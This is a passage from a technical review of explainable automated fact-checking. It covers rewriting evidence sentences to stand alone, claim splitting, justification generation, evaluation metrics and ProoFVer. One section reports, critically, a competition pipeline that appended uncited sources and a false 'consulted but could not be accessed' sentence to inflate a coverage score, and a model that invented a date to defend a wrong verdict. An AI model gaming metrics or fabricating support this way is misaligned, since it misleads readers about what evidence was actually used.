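The mention of Moscow does no harm here, but the rewriter must have added it from memory, and the wrong city would have looked just as convincing. An explanation that displayed the last version as evidence would attribute to the source a detail that isn't in it.

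### What counts as a valid rewrite

Researchers call this kind of rewriting decontextualisation. Choi and colleagues consider a rewrite valid if people can interpret it without any context, and if it is then true under exactly the same conditions as the original sentence was when read with the sentences before it.

This definition leaves out anything the sentence only suggests. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup and gets the sentence about the 2018 final in reply, the reply suggests that it hasn't, but a valid rewrite need not preserve that suggestion. The rewrite also need not put a date on "thus far", because the phrase's meaning depends on when the sentence was written, not on the surrounding text. Both omissions can cause problems for claim verification, because a checker may need the suggestion to refute a claim, and an undated "thus far" is poor evidence a few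 years later.

Annotators could make six kinds of edit:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or noun phrase | "the copper statue" becomes "the Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a linking phrase | "For instance" disappears from the start of a sentence |
| Narrow a noun phrase | "all fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
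| Narrow the whole sentence | A film won a prize "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Add background | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" |

The last kind is optional. It makes a sentence easier to read but is not needed to fix its meaning.

Some sentences need more than small edits before they can be understood alone. An article on thermodynamic temperature explains that melting ice takes about 80 times as much energy as warming the same mass of water by one degree. The next sentence is "The metals' ratios are even greater". A rewriter would have to add nearly all of the previous sentence to explain that comparison, so a system would do better to display both sentences.

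In the training set of 11,290 sentences, annotators rewrote 60%, left 31% as they were and marked 9% as impossible to rewrite. That last share would probably be higher in most evidence collections, because the sentences all came from Wikipedia and the researchers had excluded plot summaries. In a pilot study, they found news and literary texts much harder to rewrite, and they expected similar trouble with social media posts.

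People also disagreed about what a reader needs. When the researchers checked 100 of the annotators' rewrites, they judged 88 both correct and fluent. In another comparison, they found 78.5% of human rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 67.5% for the best model they trained. That model seldom invented facts, and its most common error was leaving something unexplained.

Choi and colleagues tested whether rewriting helps readers by showing answers to 150 questions in different forms and collecting about ten ratings per question for each comparison.

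| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten or original sentence | 730 | 426 | 364 |
| Rewritten sentence or whole paragraph | 850 | 456 | 234 |
| Original sentence or whole paragraph | 741 | 505 | 274 |

The preference for rewritten sentences was statistically significant in both comparisons. But people wrote these rewrites, and the test measured readers' preferences rather than their understanding. Readers also sometimes disliked extra detail. When the question was when "The Rising of the Moon" was written, raters tended to prefer the answer without the rewrite's explanation that this was an Irish ballad about a battle between the United Irishmen and the British Army. Someone reading a verdict is in a similar position, because they usually know the subject from the claim.

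### One reading, and as little added as possible

A claim taken from a longer text, such as a biography written by a language model, also needs to be rewritten so that it can be read alone. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, discuss a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which states that "she" won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because evidence about another person of that name could seem to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this, but adding her birth date and club as well would make the claim harder to verify, because the evidence would have to confirm those details too.

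A good rewrite therefore has to meet two demands. It must have only one reading, and it must add as little as possible to achieve this. Gunjal and Durrett express the second demand as a formula:

*m*\* = argmax<sub>*m* ∈ *M*</sub> |*E*(*m*)|,

where *M* is the set of rewrites that meet the first demand, and *E*(*m*) is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite *m*. The formula selects the rewrite with the most supporting documents. For example, a claim about Jason Martin could call him a "rugby player" or a "former player for North Queensland Cowboys". If 40 documents supported the first version and six supported the second, the first would win. The bare name might match even more documents, but it is ambiguous and so does not belong to *M*.

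This is more an ideal than a procedure, because a system can't count the supporting documents before it has searched for them. The formula also can't rank versions of a false claim that no document supports, since they all score zero. In practice, Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 Turbo identify the main subject, recall whether anyone else had the same name, and choose a distinguishing detail such as a profession. The model relies on its memory for this, so it could easily miss an obscure namesake.

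The researchers measured the harm from adding too much context on 812 claims, using two existing prompting methods for rewriting. In one case, "The album was released in 2018" became a statement about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. If an article confirmed the date but didn't mention that the album was a compilation, a strict checker would reject a correct date. The researchers generated articles with gaps of this kind and found that an unnecessary addition changed the verdict for 1.7% of rewrites from the more restrained prompt and 9.6% from the simpler one. At a rate of 6%, an answer with 15 claims would have about a 60% chance of containing at least one such rewrite, if they occurred independently.

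A second test used 726 claims about people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on evidence about the right person. The last three columns come from a hand check of 25 claims. The prompt from SAFE, a tool for checking long answers, was the more restrained of the two.

| Rewriting method | Correct verdicts | Average words | Just enough added | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
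|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 7.6 | – | – | – |
| Simple prompt | 76.2% | 15.6 | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| SAFE prompt | 73.4% | 9.9 | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Molecular Facts | 74.7% | 15.0 | 52% | 24% | 24% |

The simple prompt led to the most correct verdicts even though it padded more than half of the claims, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a rewrite. When the human label was "not supported", every method got less than 40% of the verdicts right.

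### Judging a rewrite by its effect on the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, doubt that people can reliably judge whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but if he was talking about electric vehicles, a system might find that he opposes regulation in healthcare and wrongly reject the claim. A claim that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency by halting the Florida recount looks incomplete, even though "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court.

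They propose comparing the claim *C* with *C*<sub>max</sub>, a version that includes all the available context. The system searches for evidence for each version separately and checks whether the evidence supports that version. If the evidence for *C* supports *C*, the system also checks whether it supports *C*<sub>max</sub>. The table gives the results for claims that their own system, Claimify, extracted from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, with Google as the search engine.

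| *C* supported by its evidence | *C*<sub>max</sub> supported by its evidence | *C*<sub>max</sub> supported by the evidence for *C* | Assessment | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* already had all its context | – | – | good | 16.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | good | 47.6% |
| yes | yes | no | right verdict, perhaps for the wrong reason | 7.9% |
| yes | no | yes | good, and *C* searches better | 5.8% |
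| yes | no | no | bad | 6.5% |
| no | yes | – | bad | 5.0% |
| no | no | – | good | 10.8% |

The third row matters most for explanations. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate it with a sentence that describes Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A system that leaves out the context might extract "Miller has been described as an architect" and find a web page about John Miller, who designs buildings. Both the claim and the original sentence would count as supported, but the displayed evidence would be about the wrong man.

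Claimify reached a good outcome for 80.6% of claims, while the three other systems scored between 78.2% and 78.4%. The differences are small, and the measure has weaknesses. *C*<sub>max</sub> is so demanding that it can fail because the evidence omits a trivial detail, and that failure counts against *C*. When both versions are unsupported, the outcome counts as good even if they failed for unrelated reasons. The measure also doesn't test whether a reader can understand the claim alone. Someone who knows nothing about the 2000 election would still have to ask which court halted the recount, even though the search engine found the right one.

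Two features of Claimify would be useful in any rewriting system. It puts inferred words in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". It also extracts nothing from a sentence unless the context makes the meaning clear enough that a group of readers would be likely to agree on the interpretation.

### Splitting a claim into parts

Many systems split a claim before checking it, so that one false detail doesn't cause the rest to be rejected. Metropolitansky and Larson note that there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting. The claim that California and New York banned plastic bags contains one claim about each state, but it also implies that California exists.

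Splitting a sentence often removes context that rewriting then has to restore. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Liam Neeson, which says that "he" first gained recognition in the mid-1990s for his role in *Schindler's List*. Splitting it first produced "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s." The rewriter then replaced "He" with "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland", so a checker would also have to confirm where he is from. Rewriting before splitting avoided that addition but produced a new statement, that his recognition came after the film's release. This order also tends to repeat the same background in several parts.

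DnDScore gives the checker two versions of each statement, one bare and one rewritten to make sense alone. The checker is instructed to judge only the bare version and use the other as context. Wanner and colleagues tested this on biographies written by 12 language models. Compared with checking the bare statements alone, DnDScore changed 17% of the judgements, nearly all from unsupported to supported. Many of these changes are probably corrections, since a checker can hardly verify a statement about "she" without knowing who she is. But the study did not compare the judgements with human labels, so it does not establish how many were right.

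One of DnDScore's examples also shows a risk. The original statement, "He began his wrestling career", was true of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, but the rewriter gave him the real name of a different wrestler. A checker that read only the rewritten statement rejected it. DnDScore accepted the original statement despite the wrong name, as intended. But if the interface then displayed the rewritten version with the label "supported", it would present the false name as verified.

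Splitting a claim can also make verdicts worse. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) split 399 complex claims from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators gave each part a verdict and marked the sentences that justified it. A 14-billion-parameter model then judged only the full claims that were either true or false.

| What the model received | F-score |
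|---|---|
| Whole claim with all its evidence | 0.56 |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Parts with their correct verdicts, matching evidence for each | 0.63 |
| Parts with matching evidence but no verdicts | 0.55 |

Akhter and colleagues emphasise matching evidence to each part of a claim. Their results suggest that this is not enough, because the advantage of splitting claims disappeared when the model no longer received the correct verdicts on the parts, which a working system would not have. When another step predicted those verdicts, the score was 0.60 with matching evidence and 0.43 with repeated evidence. On a larger dataset, splitting claims and repeating all the evidence lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) likewise reports that earlier work found no consistent benefit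 from splitting across claims of different lengths and checkers of different strengths.

Splitting a passage into parts may also introduce errors. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers to veterinary questions, includes a hand check of 120 passages and their parts. Eleven had problems, including five slight shifts in meaning and two unresolved references. Correcting them made little difference to the overall scores.

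### Whether rewriting helps a search

Words like "he" or "the government" give a keyword search engine little to match, so rewriting a claim to specify who is meant should help it find evidence. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) tested this on claims taken from web pages. Its system first picks out the sentences most central to a page. It then generates a question about each name, pronoun or phrase that might be unclear, answers the question from the whole document, and passes the answers to a model that rewrites the sentence. In a news story about electric scooters, "Bird" became "California scooter sharing start-up Bird".

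The researchers used 149 sentences as search queries before and after this step. The system rewrote only 21 of them, and 17 of those retrieved better evidence. Because the other 128 queries stayed the same, the average gains were small. The share of relevant results rose from 35.5% to 36.9% among the first three results and from 61.3% to 62.3% among the first ten.

The gain per rewritten sentence is unclear. The paper reports 1.21 points, but an average gain of 1.08 points over all 149 sentences would require an average of nearly 8 points for the 21 that were rewritten. The count of 17 out of 21 is therefore more useful, though the sample is small.

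In the full set of 1,231 claims, the system left 80% unchanged as already clear and found 10% impossible to rewrite. The 80% includes the first sentences of documents, which the system is designed never to rewrite. It makes sense for a system to check first whether a sentence needs rewriting, because every unnecessary rewrite could introduce an error.

*Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025) presents a newer method, in which a language model selects the relevant pieces of context before it rewrites the sentence. For the Wikipedia sentences that Choi and colleagues collected, the context averaged 137 words, but a rewrite needed only about six of them. On questions that draw on several documents, the F-score for the answers rose from 85.7 to 87.3 when the evidence was rewritten. Rewriting the first piece of evidence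 also helped slightly in finding the next one.

A rewrite that selects its words from the source can still combine them wrongly. In one example that the paper presents as a success, a source paragraph lists the actresses who played the soap opera character Ashley Abbott. Eileen Davidson left the role in 1988, and two others played it until she came back in 1999. The rewritten sentence says that Davidson originated the role "before departing in 1988, until Davidson's return in 1999". Every detail comes from the source, but the last phrase originally described how long another actress had the part.

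### PrimeFacts: reusing evidence from fact-check articles

Professional fact-checkers have already found and explained a great deal of evidence. Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, extracted some of it from 13,106 articles by the US organisation PolitiFact. They used the journalists' hyperlinks as a guide, assuming that a sentence that links to a source probably contains evidence. Their collection, PrimeFacts, contains 49,718 such links. The researchers removed sentences that stated PolitiFact's verdict.

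They compared three ways of using an article. The first keeps each linked sentence word for word. In the second, a language model rewrites each linked sentence as a premise, a statement that makes sense on its own. In the third, the model reads the whole article and writes its own premises, citing one sentence for each. It may write no more premises than the article has linked sentences.

The model also labels each premise as a quotation, a statistic, a document (such as a law or report), context or "other". These labels could help a reader decide what to check, since checking a politician's statement involves different questions from checking an official figure. But the categories overlap. Two annotators with a background in fact-checking agreed on the type of only 58% of the rewritten premises. They disagreed mainly about what counted as context.

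The researchers then used each article's claim to search for its premises, and had language models judge the claim from those premises. A claim scores 1 if the highest-ranked result from the right article comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The search score is the average over all claims. Ranges cover the six models tested.

| Evidence | Search score | F-score, two verdicts | F-score, five verdicts |
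|---|---|---|---|
| Linked sentences, word for word | 0.43 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.21–0.28 |
| Linked sentences, rewritten | 0.46–0.59 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.22–0.35 |
| Model's own premises | 0.78–0.88 | 0.72–0.81 | 0.25–0.42 |

Rewriting improved the results for nearly every model. Letting the model choose the evidence usually helped more, although the paper's text describes that gain as the smaller one.

The search scores have a serious problem because the prompt for rewriting a sentence included the claim that was later used as the search query. The search engine matched words, so a model could raise the score by reusing the claim's wording. Sahitaj and colleagues acknowledge that overlap with the claim may have helped the model's own premises, but it could have helped the rewritten sentences too. The verdict scores have a related problem because the model had read the fact-checker's argument before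 it wrote the premises. A fairer test would hide the claim during rewriting and then search with a new claim on the same subject, which is how people would want to reuse this evidence.

To measure whether a rewrite preserves the meaning of its source, the researchers multiply two numbers and average the result over all premises:

*E*(*p*, *s*) · (1 − *O*(*p*, *s*)).

Here *E* is the probability, according to another model, that the premise *p* entails the source sentence *s*, and *O* is the share of words in *p* that also appear in *s*. The second factor stops a system from scoring well by copying *s*. They call this a faithfulness score, but it does not measure what a model relied on to reach a verdict.

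It also does not detect false additions. In one of their examples, "The rate doubled in 2016" becomes a statement that the unemployment rate doubled in 2016, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Five of the 13 words come from the original, so the second factor is about 0.62. If the figure had come from a different agency, the premise would still entail the original sentence and the score would hardly change. Adding more invented details could raise it.

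The human check is more reassuring. The two annotators reviewed 100 premises that the strongest model had rewritten and 100 of its own, and found no factual inconsistencies. They rated most as complete without further context. Even so, Sahitaj and colleagues advise users to treat the premises as suggestions and compare them with the original sentences. PrimeFacts also stores each premise separately, so if an article combined two facts to reach its conclusion, the connection is lost.

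### Checking a rewrite against its source

These studies suggest a procedure that a person or a program could follow:

1. Read the rewrite without its source and mark any word that still needs explaining. *TriQua* (2026) has a language model do this in the role of a "naive reader". If the source explains the word, the rewrite should have done so. If the source is equally vague, the vagueness should stay.
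2. List every difference from the original sentence, and find the words in the source that justify each addition. Remove anything that came from memory, and put inferences in brackets.
3. Check what each added phrase refers to, and whether a deletion has changed the meaning. Every word about Ashley Abbott came from the source, and "an architect" is not the same as "the architect of Trump's immigration policies".
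4. Give up if the source allows more than one reading. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tell the model to output "Cannot be decontextualized" in such cases. A system can then display the original sentence with its neighbours.
5. Compute the verdict twice, once with the rewrite and once with the original sentence in its paragraph. If the verdicts differ, find out which edit is responsible.

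The original sentence should remain visible even after its rewrite passes these checks. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators were able to switch between an extracted statement and its rewritten version while looking for evidence. Readers of a verdict could have the same option.

An example from Deng and colleagues shows why readers would need the original sentence as well as the rewritten one. In the original, "he" hinted at providing American resources to some group during his 2008 State of the Union address. The system replaced "he" with "President Obama", and the paper presents this as a successful rewrite. But George W. Bush gave that address. The article may have contained the mistake, or the system may have picked the wrong president. A reader who saw only the rewritten sentence would naturally blame the article. Seeing the original too would show the reader that the name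 had been added and could be checked.

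## Writing the justification

Once a system has readable evidence, it can write a justification linking the evidence to the verdict. The main methods differ in their inputs. The oldest need an article in which a professional fact-checker has already explained the verdict. Others use source documents, and some of these methods are also given the verdict, which limits what their text can show.

### Shortening a finished fact-check

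*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) treated writing the justification as summarisation. It used about 12,700 fact-checks from PolitiFact, each ending with a short summary of the reasons for the verdict. The rest of each article averages 39 sentences, and a model had to pick the four that best matched the summary. To create training examples, the researchers marked the four sentences in each article that shared the most two-word sequences with the summary.

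A second model read the same article and predicted the verdict on PolitiFact's six-point scale. The researchers then trained a single network on both tasks, with some layers in common, by minimising

0.9 · *L*<sub>sentences</sub> + 0.1 · *L*<sub>verdict</sub>,

where each *L* is a penalty for errors on one task.

Joint training raised the F-score for verdicts only from 0.313 to 0.323. The sentences the jointly trained model selected had slightly lower ROUGE scores, which count the words or word sequences two texts share (35.1 against 35.7 for single words). But three annotators who ranked explanations for 40 claims slightly preferred the jointly trained model's, giving them an average rank of 1.90 against 2.03, where 1 is best. The human summaries averaged 1.58.

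One claim was that over half of 1.3 million temporary mortgage modifications had defaulted. The separately trained model mostly picked sentences that repeated the claim, while the jointly trained one also picked a sentence giving the number of cancellations as 699,924, slightly more than half. Joint training should help in this way because predicting the verdict requires attention to the decisive facts. But the part of the network that predicts the verdict still takes the whole article as input, so it does not have to rely on the four sentences shown to the reader.

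Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini (2023), in *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations*, ran 960 experiments on summarising articles from PolitiFact and the British organisation Full Fact. They got good results by picking the sentences most similar to the claim, keeping them in their original order and having a language model rewrite them. When they had no training examples from a website, showing its selected sentences unchanged could work better.

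All these methods require a fact-check article, which nobody writes until someone has checked the claim, so they can't explain the verdict on a new claim. They can still shorten a long article for people who would not read it.

### Writing from source documents

Zeng and Gao removed this requirement in *JustiLM* (2024). Their model writes from retrieved documents and uses the finished fact-check only as extra guidance during training. With few training examples, it outperformed Atlas, another model that retrieves documents, and also Flan-T5 and Llama 2 prompted with examples. Training it to predict the verdict too improved its verdicts by a large margin.

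The task is much harder without the finished article. In *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers*, Feher, Khered and colleagues (2024) trained the same small model once on Full Fact articles and once on snippets from Google search results. Its ROUGE score for single words was 35.5 with the articles and 25.2 with the snippets. For the claim that Britain is the world's third largest military power, the snippet version produced the explanation "This is based on military spending, not military spending." Current models rarely produce such nonsense, but the comparison suggests that much of the earlier systems' success came from the journalist's argument in the input.

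### Whole articles with a given verdict

Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, proposed generating the full article that a fact-checker would publish instead of a paragraph. Their system, QRAFT, uses language models to plan, write and edit the text. Professional fact-checkers still preferred articles written by people, and QRAFT sometimes failed to build an argument from the evidence to the verdict.

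CheckThat!, a recurring set of competitions in automated fact-checking, adopted this task in 2026. As Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) explain in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, participants receive the claim, its verdict and the documents that the fact-checkers consulted. They don't have to find evidence or verify anything. The final score is the average of four measures:

- **Entailment** is the extent to which the generated article and the professional one entail each other.
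- **Citation recall** is the share of cited sentences that their sources, taken together, support.
- **Citation precision** also requires every source cited for a sentence to be necessary.
- **Evidence coverage** is the share of supplied sources that the article cites anywhere, whether or not they support anything.

Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe the system that came third of nine. They call it "verdict-anchored", and it works in four steps:

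1. A program discards documents that are empty or have little in common with the claim, which are often cookie banners or paywall messages. For long documents it compares mainly the opening, so it may also discard a report that reaches the subject late.
2. It groups similar documents and selects the sentences closest to the claim, reserving a place for at least one from each document.
3. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, receives the claim, the selected sentences and the professional fact-checkers' verdict, and writes the article.
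4. Another program repairs badly formatted citations and appends any source that the article mentions without citing. It also adds a sentence listing the discarded documents as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed".

The table compares this system with the organisers' baseline (a plain prompt to GPT-5-mini) and the system that Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026) describe in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*.

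| Measure | Baseline | Truong and Tian | Hasan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.298 | 0.295 | 0.245 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.337 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.339 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.902 | 0.394 |
| Average | 0.272 | 0.428 | 0.329 |

Coverage accounts for 0.143 of Truong and Tian's 0.156 lead over the baseline. Without coverage, the averages would be 0.25, 0.27 and 0.31, and Hasan and colleagues would be ahead. Truong and Tian acknowledge that they added the extra citations for the scoring program and that these don't reflect any use of the sources. The added sentence would also mislead a reader, because the program may have discarded an accessible document whose opening did not resemble the claim, and nobody consulted it.

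Neither system beat the baseline on entailment, the only measure that compares the generated article's argument with the professionals'. Length may partly explain the result for Hasan and colleagues, who asked for 250 to 450 words, while the professional articles average 2,105. But they also found, as Sahnan and colleagues did, that the generated articles present relevant, correctly sourced facts without building the argument that connects them to the verdict.

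### Why such an article cannot show how the verdict was reached

In the verdict-anchored system, journalists have already reached the verdict, perhaps years earlier, and the model only writes an article explaining it. This is the predict-then-explain design with people making the prediction. Because the system doesn't produce the verdict, the article can't describe how the system reached it. The model also has no record of how the journalists weighed the sources, so at best it can construct an argument they might have made.

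If the supplied verdict were wrong, the model would still be asked to justify it. Devasier's model invented a date when forced to defend a wrong verdict. Truong and Tian did not test this, though it would be easy to swap the verdicts on some claims and count how many of the model's articles disputed them.

Truong and Tian measured the effect of supplying the verdict, using 200 development claims. The average score rose from 0.313 to 0.430. Citation precision rose from 0.051 to 0.210, but entailment only from 0.298 to 0.311. They suggest that a model that doesn't have to work out a conclusion can concentrate on its citations. Supplying the verdict therefore seems to have helped the model find support for its sentences much more than it helped reconstruct the professionals' reasoning.

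Hasan and colleagues treat the supplied verdict as strong but open to question. One prompt instructs the model to record any conflict between the evidence and the verdict in its plan, and the next tells it to explain that conflict in the article instead of rationalising the verdict. This safeguard is sensible but works only if the model detects the conflict, and Hasan and colleagues do not report how often it did.

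*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) also puts the verdict in the prompt and requires a conclusion consistent with it. This is reasonable for a newsroom that has checked a claim and wants a first draft, but it would be misleading to publish the same text as an account of how software checked the claim.

### Rewarding explanations that help another model

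FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model by Si and colleagues, judges whether a document supports a claim by writing out its working, then an explanation for the user, and then its verdict. Its training begins with explanations written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. The researchers kept an explanation only if it came with the correct verdict and made the model they were training more likely to give that verdict.

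Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score is

*R* = *R*<sub>verdict</sub> + *R*<sub>explanation</sub> + *R*<sub>format</sub>,

and each term is 0 or 1. *R*<sub>verdict</sub> is 1 if the verdict is correct, and *R*<sub>format</sub> is 1 if the answer has the required layout. For *R*<sub>explanation</sub>, a "novice" model, an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B, reads the document, the claim and the explanation. The term is 1 if the novice then gives the correct verdict.

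This makes the explanation useful to someone other than its author. Removing the explanation reward lowered the average rating GPT-4.1 gave the explanations from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100, and the average F-score for verdicts on 12 datasets from 86.4 to 85.7. The full model's F-score was about level with GPT-5.2's 86.1, at a small fraction of the cost.

However, the reward doesn't ensure that the explanation is grounded. An invented reason that pointed to the correct verdict would earn the same reward as a real one. An explanation that only stated the verdict might also earn it, if the novice accepted the verdict without a reason. The novice also has the document, so it may answer correctly on easy claims whatever the explanation contains.

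The reward compares the novice's answer with the correct label, so the explanation doesn't have to agree with the model's own verdict. If FaithLens explained correctly why a claim was unsupported and then labelled it supported, it would lose the point for the verdict and keep the one for the explanation. The reward also doesn't measure faithfulness, since an explanation can lead the novice to the correct label even if FaithLens reached that label for different reasons.

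### Comparing the reasons with those of human fact-checkers

*Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared reasons written by language models with those of experts. It used 84 false health claims that cite a real study but misrepresent it, each reviewed by the fact-checking site Health Feedback. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B judged each claim and explained their verdicts.

When an explanation gave the correct verdict, "incorrect", GPT-5 then copied phrases from it into a graph. Each path in the graph runs from the claim through the study's context and findings to a premise that exposes the misuse, and ends in a named fallacy, such as hasty generalisation. Three models rated how similar each path was to the expert's path. A path matched if it named the same fallacy and its parts had roughly the same meaning.

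A model's path that didn't match the expert's could still be valid. On a claim about hydroxychloroquine, the expert and a model both identified a hasty generalisation, but the model also found that the claim left out relevant evidence. The researchers accepted such extra paths if the study supported every part and the three models rated them fully relevant and sufficient for the verdict.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
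|---|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected, no study supplied | 84.9% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| False claims rejected, full study supplied | 74.6% | 44.6% | 73.4% |
| Paths in the explanations | 158 | 84 | 127 |
| Paths that matched the expert's | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Other paths accepted as valid | 62.7% | 75.0% | 70.1% |
| Paths not accepted | 18.3% | 13.1% | 19.7% |

Most paths differed from the expert's, but most of the differing paths were still good reasons for the verdict. Similarity to one expert's explanation is therefore a poor test of whether an argument is sound, and the entailment score in CheckThat! has the same problem. Claude had the highest share of acceptable paths, but these came only from the minority of claims it judged correctly.

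The first two rows, which matter more for judging the explanations, show that all three models rejected more of the false claims when they had no study to read. The prompts differed, and because every claim was false, a model that tended to reject claims would score well regardless of skill. Even so, the models could often reach "incorrect" without the study that their explanations discussed, so a path that matches the expert's does not prove that the model relied on the study.

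The acceptance rates also need some caution because the three models under test were also the judges. In addition, one author, who knew which model had written each path, rechecked the paths that had failed the test for support in the study. For Qwen, the recheck raised the share of paths that counted as grounded but unlike the expert's from 49.6% to 81.1%.

### Adapting an explanation to the reader

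In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) rewrite an existing explanation for a particular reader. Their system, PERPL, receives the claim, verdict, evidence, original explanation and a reader profile. The profile covers age, education, news habits and how far the person prefers deliberation to intuition.

To create training material, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote four versions of each explanation: one direct, one organised around the evidence, one around the reasoning and one in plain language. A second model then checked that each version preserved the meaning of the verdict, that the evidence supported every factual statement and that nothing overstated the evidence. A separate audit checked that the four styles were distinct. The researchers used a claim only if all four versions passed within two rounds of revision.

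A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, simulated the readers and chose the version that suited each profile. PERPL learned from these choices, including those where paired profiles had opposite preferences, and later from comparisons among its own rewrites.

On 271 test claims with ten profiles each, 95.8% of PERPL's rewrites passed the content audit. The simulated readers preferred them to the originals in 85% to 95% of cases, depending on which of three models simulated the readers. Claude Sonnet 5's rewrites were preferred in 83% to 86% of cases, but only 83.2% passed the audit. A system optimised for preference alone could therefore easily choose less accurate text.

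The audit catches false additions, but two versions can both pass and still give readers different information, because the instructions let different styles use different parts of the evidence. One test claim was that the Earth has more than enough plant life to absorb carbon dioxide. A reader described as intuitive got two sentences stating that the claim is refuted and that carbon dioxide has built up because plants and oceans can't absorb it fast enough. Two deliberative readers got longer texts, which added that the evidence did not measure how much carbon dioxide nature could absorb.

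The two longer texts also differed on what the evidence refuted. In one, the claim was refuted as a statement about the Earth's capacity to absorb the additional carbon dioxide. In the other, the conclusion covered only the current rate of absorption, because the evidence did not quantify total capacity. To keep the content constant, an audit would have to compare the versions and require each to include the qualifications that affect the conclusion. Real readers' preferences might also differ from those a model predicts for their profile, and Wen and colleagues plan to collect human preferences next.

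### Judging the quality of the text

ROUGE takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but its scores rise with any wording shared with the reference text. Russo and colleagues point out that a program could score well by writing "It is not true that" followed by the claim. PolitiFact's summaries repeat much of the claim, mostly in their first sentence, so this output would overlap considerably with them without giving any reason for the verdict.

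ROUGE can also fail to detect that two explanations agree. Feher and colleagues used a claim that Britain's Test and Trace programme was testing 330,000 people a day for Covid-19. The human explanation put the real figure at around 52,000, while the model wrote that 366,397 people were newly tested in a week. That is about 52,300 a day, so the two explanations agree, but ROUGE does not account for the division. Feher and colleagues also found cases where models with similar scores began their explanations of the same claim with opposite verdicts.

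Language models used as judges can recognise such differences in meaning, but they have biases. When Wen and colleagues reordered the four explanations a model was choosing among, it made the same choice only 58.9% of the time. GPT-5.6-Luna, acting as the reader, preferred its own rewrites to the originals in 92% of cases, while two other judges preferred Luna's rewrites in 74% and 71%. Qwen3.8-27B did not favour its own rewrites.

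GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's explanations only where the verdict was correct, so the high scores don't measure how convincing the explanations are when the verdict is wrong. In a human comparison on 120 examples, people found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but they found them less readable in 23% and more readable in 15%.

Human ratings are the usual standard for checking the other measures, but people often disagree. Feher and colleagues had three crowd workers answer questions about each of 2,621 explanations. Depending on the question, all three agreed on only 12% to 24% of the explanations, less than the 25% expected if they had answered yes or no at random. The researchers discarded the least reliable workers and trained a model to predict the remaining ratings. On the more objective questions, such as whether an explanation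 contradicted the article, the best correlation between its predictions and the ratings was about 0.7, where 0 is chance. The correlation was much lower for whether an explanation was convincing. Some of the correlation on objective questions may reflect agreement between the trained model and ChatGPT, which had broken ties among the workers.

Atanasova and colleagues also tried a more practical test, in which two annotators judged each claim true or false from the explanation alone. Both were right for 40% of the human summaries, 30% of the explanations from joint training and 24% of those from separate training. The figure for human summaries is low partly because verdicts such as "half-true" are hard to force into two categories. But unlike a rating, this test measures whether people can use the explanation. Researchers could extend it to explanations of wrong verdicts, where a persuasive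 text does the most harm.

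## Computing the verdict from the explanation itself

A system that is faithful by construction computes its verdict from the displayed explanation alone. Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos (2021) built one, *ProoFVer*, that works directly on claims and evidence written in ordinary sentences. Horn-rule traces can also be faithful this way, but they need facts expressed as triples.

### Seven relations between phrases

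ProoFVer uses natural logic, which replaces phrases in a sentence one at a time and tracks how each replacement affects whether the sentence is true. A phrase stands for the set of things it describes. In the table, *x* is the set for the evidence phrase, *y* is the set for the claim phrase, and *U* is the set of everything.

| Operator | Definition | Evidence | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | *x* = *y* | "Born" | "was born" |
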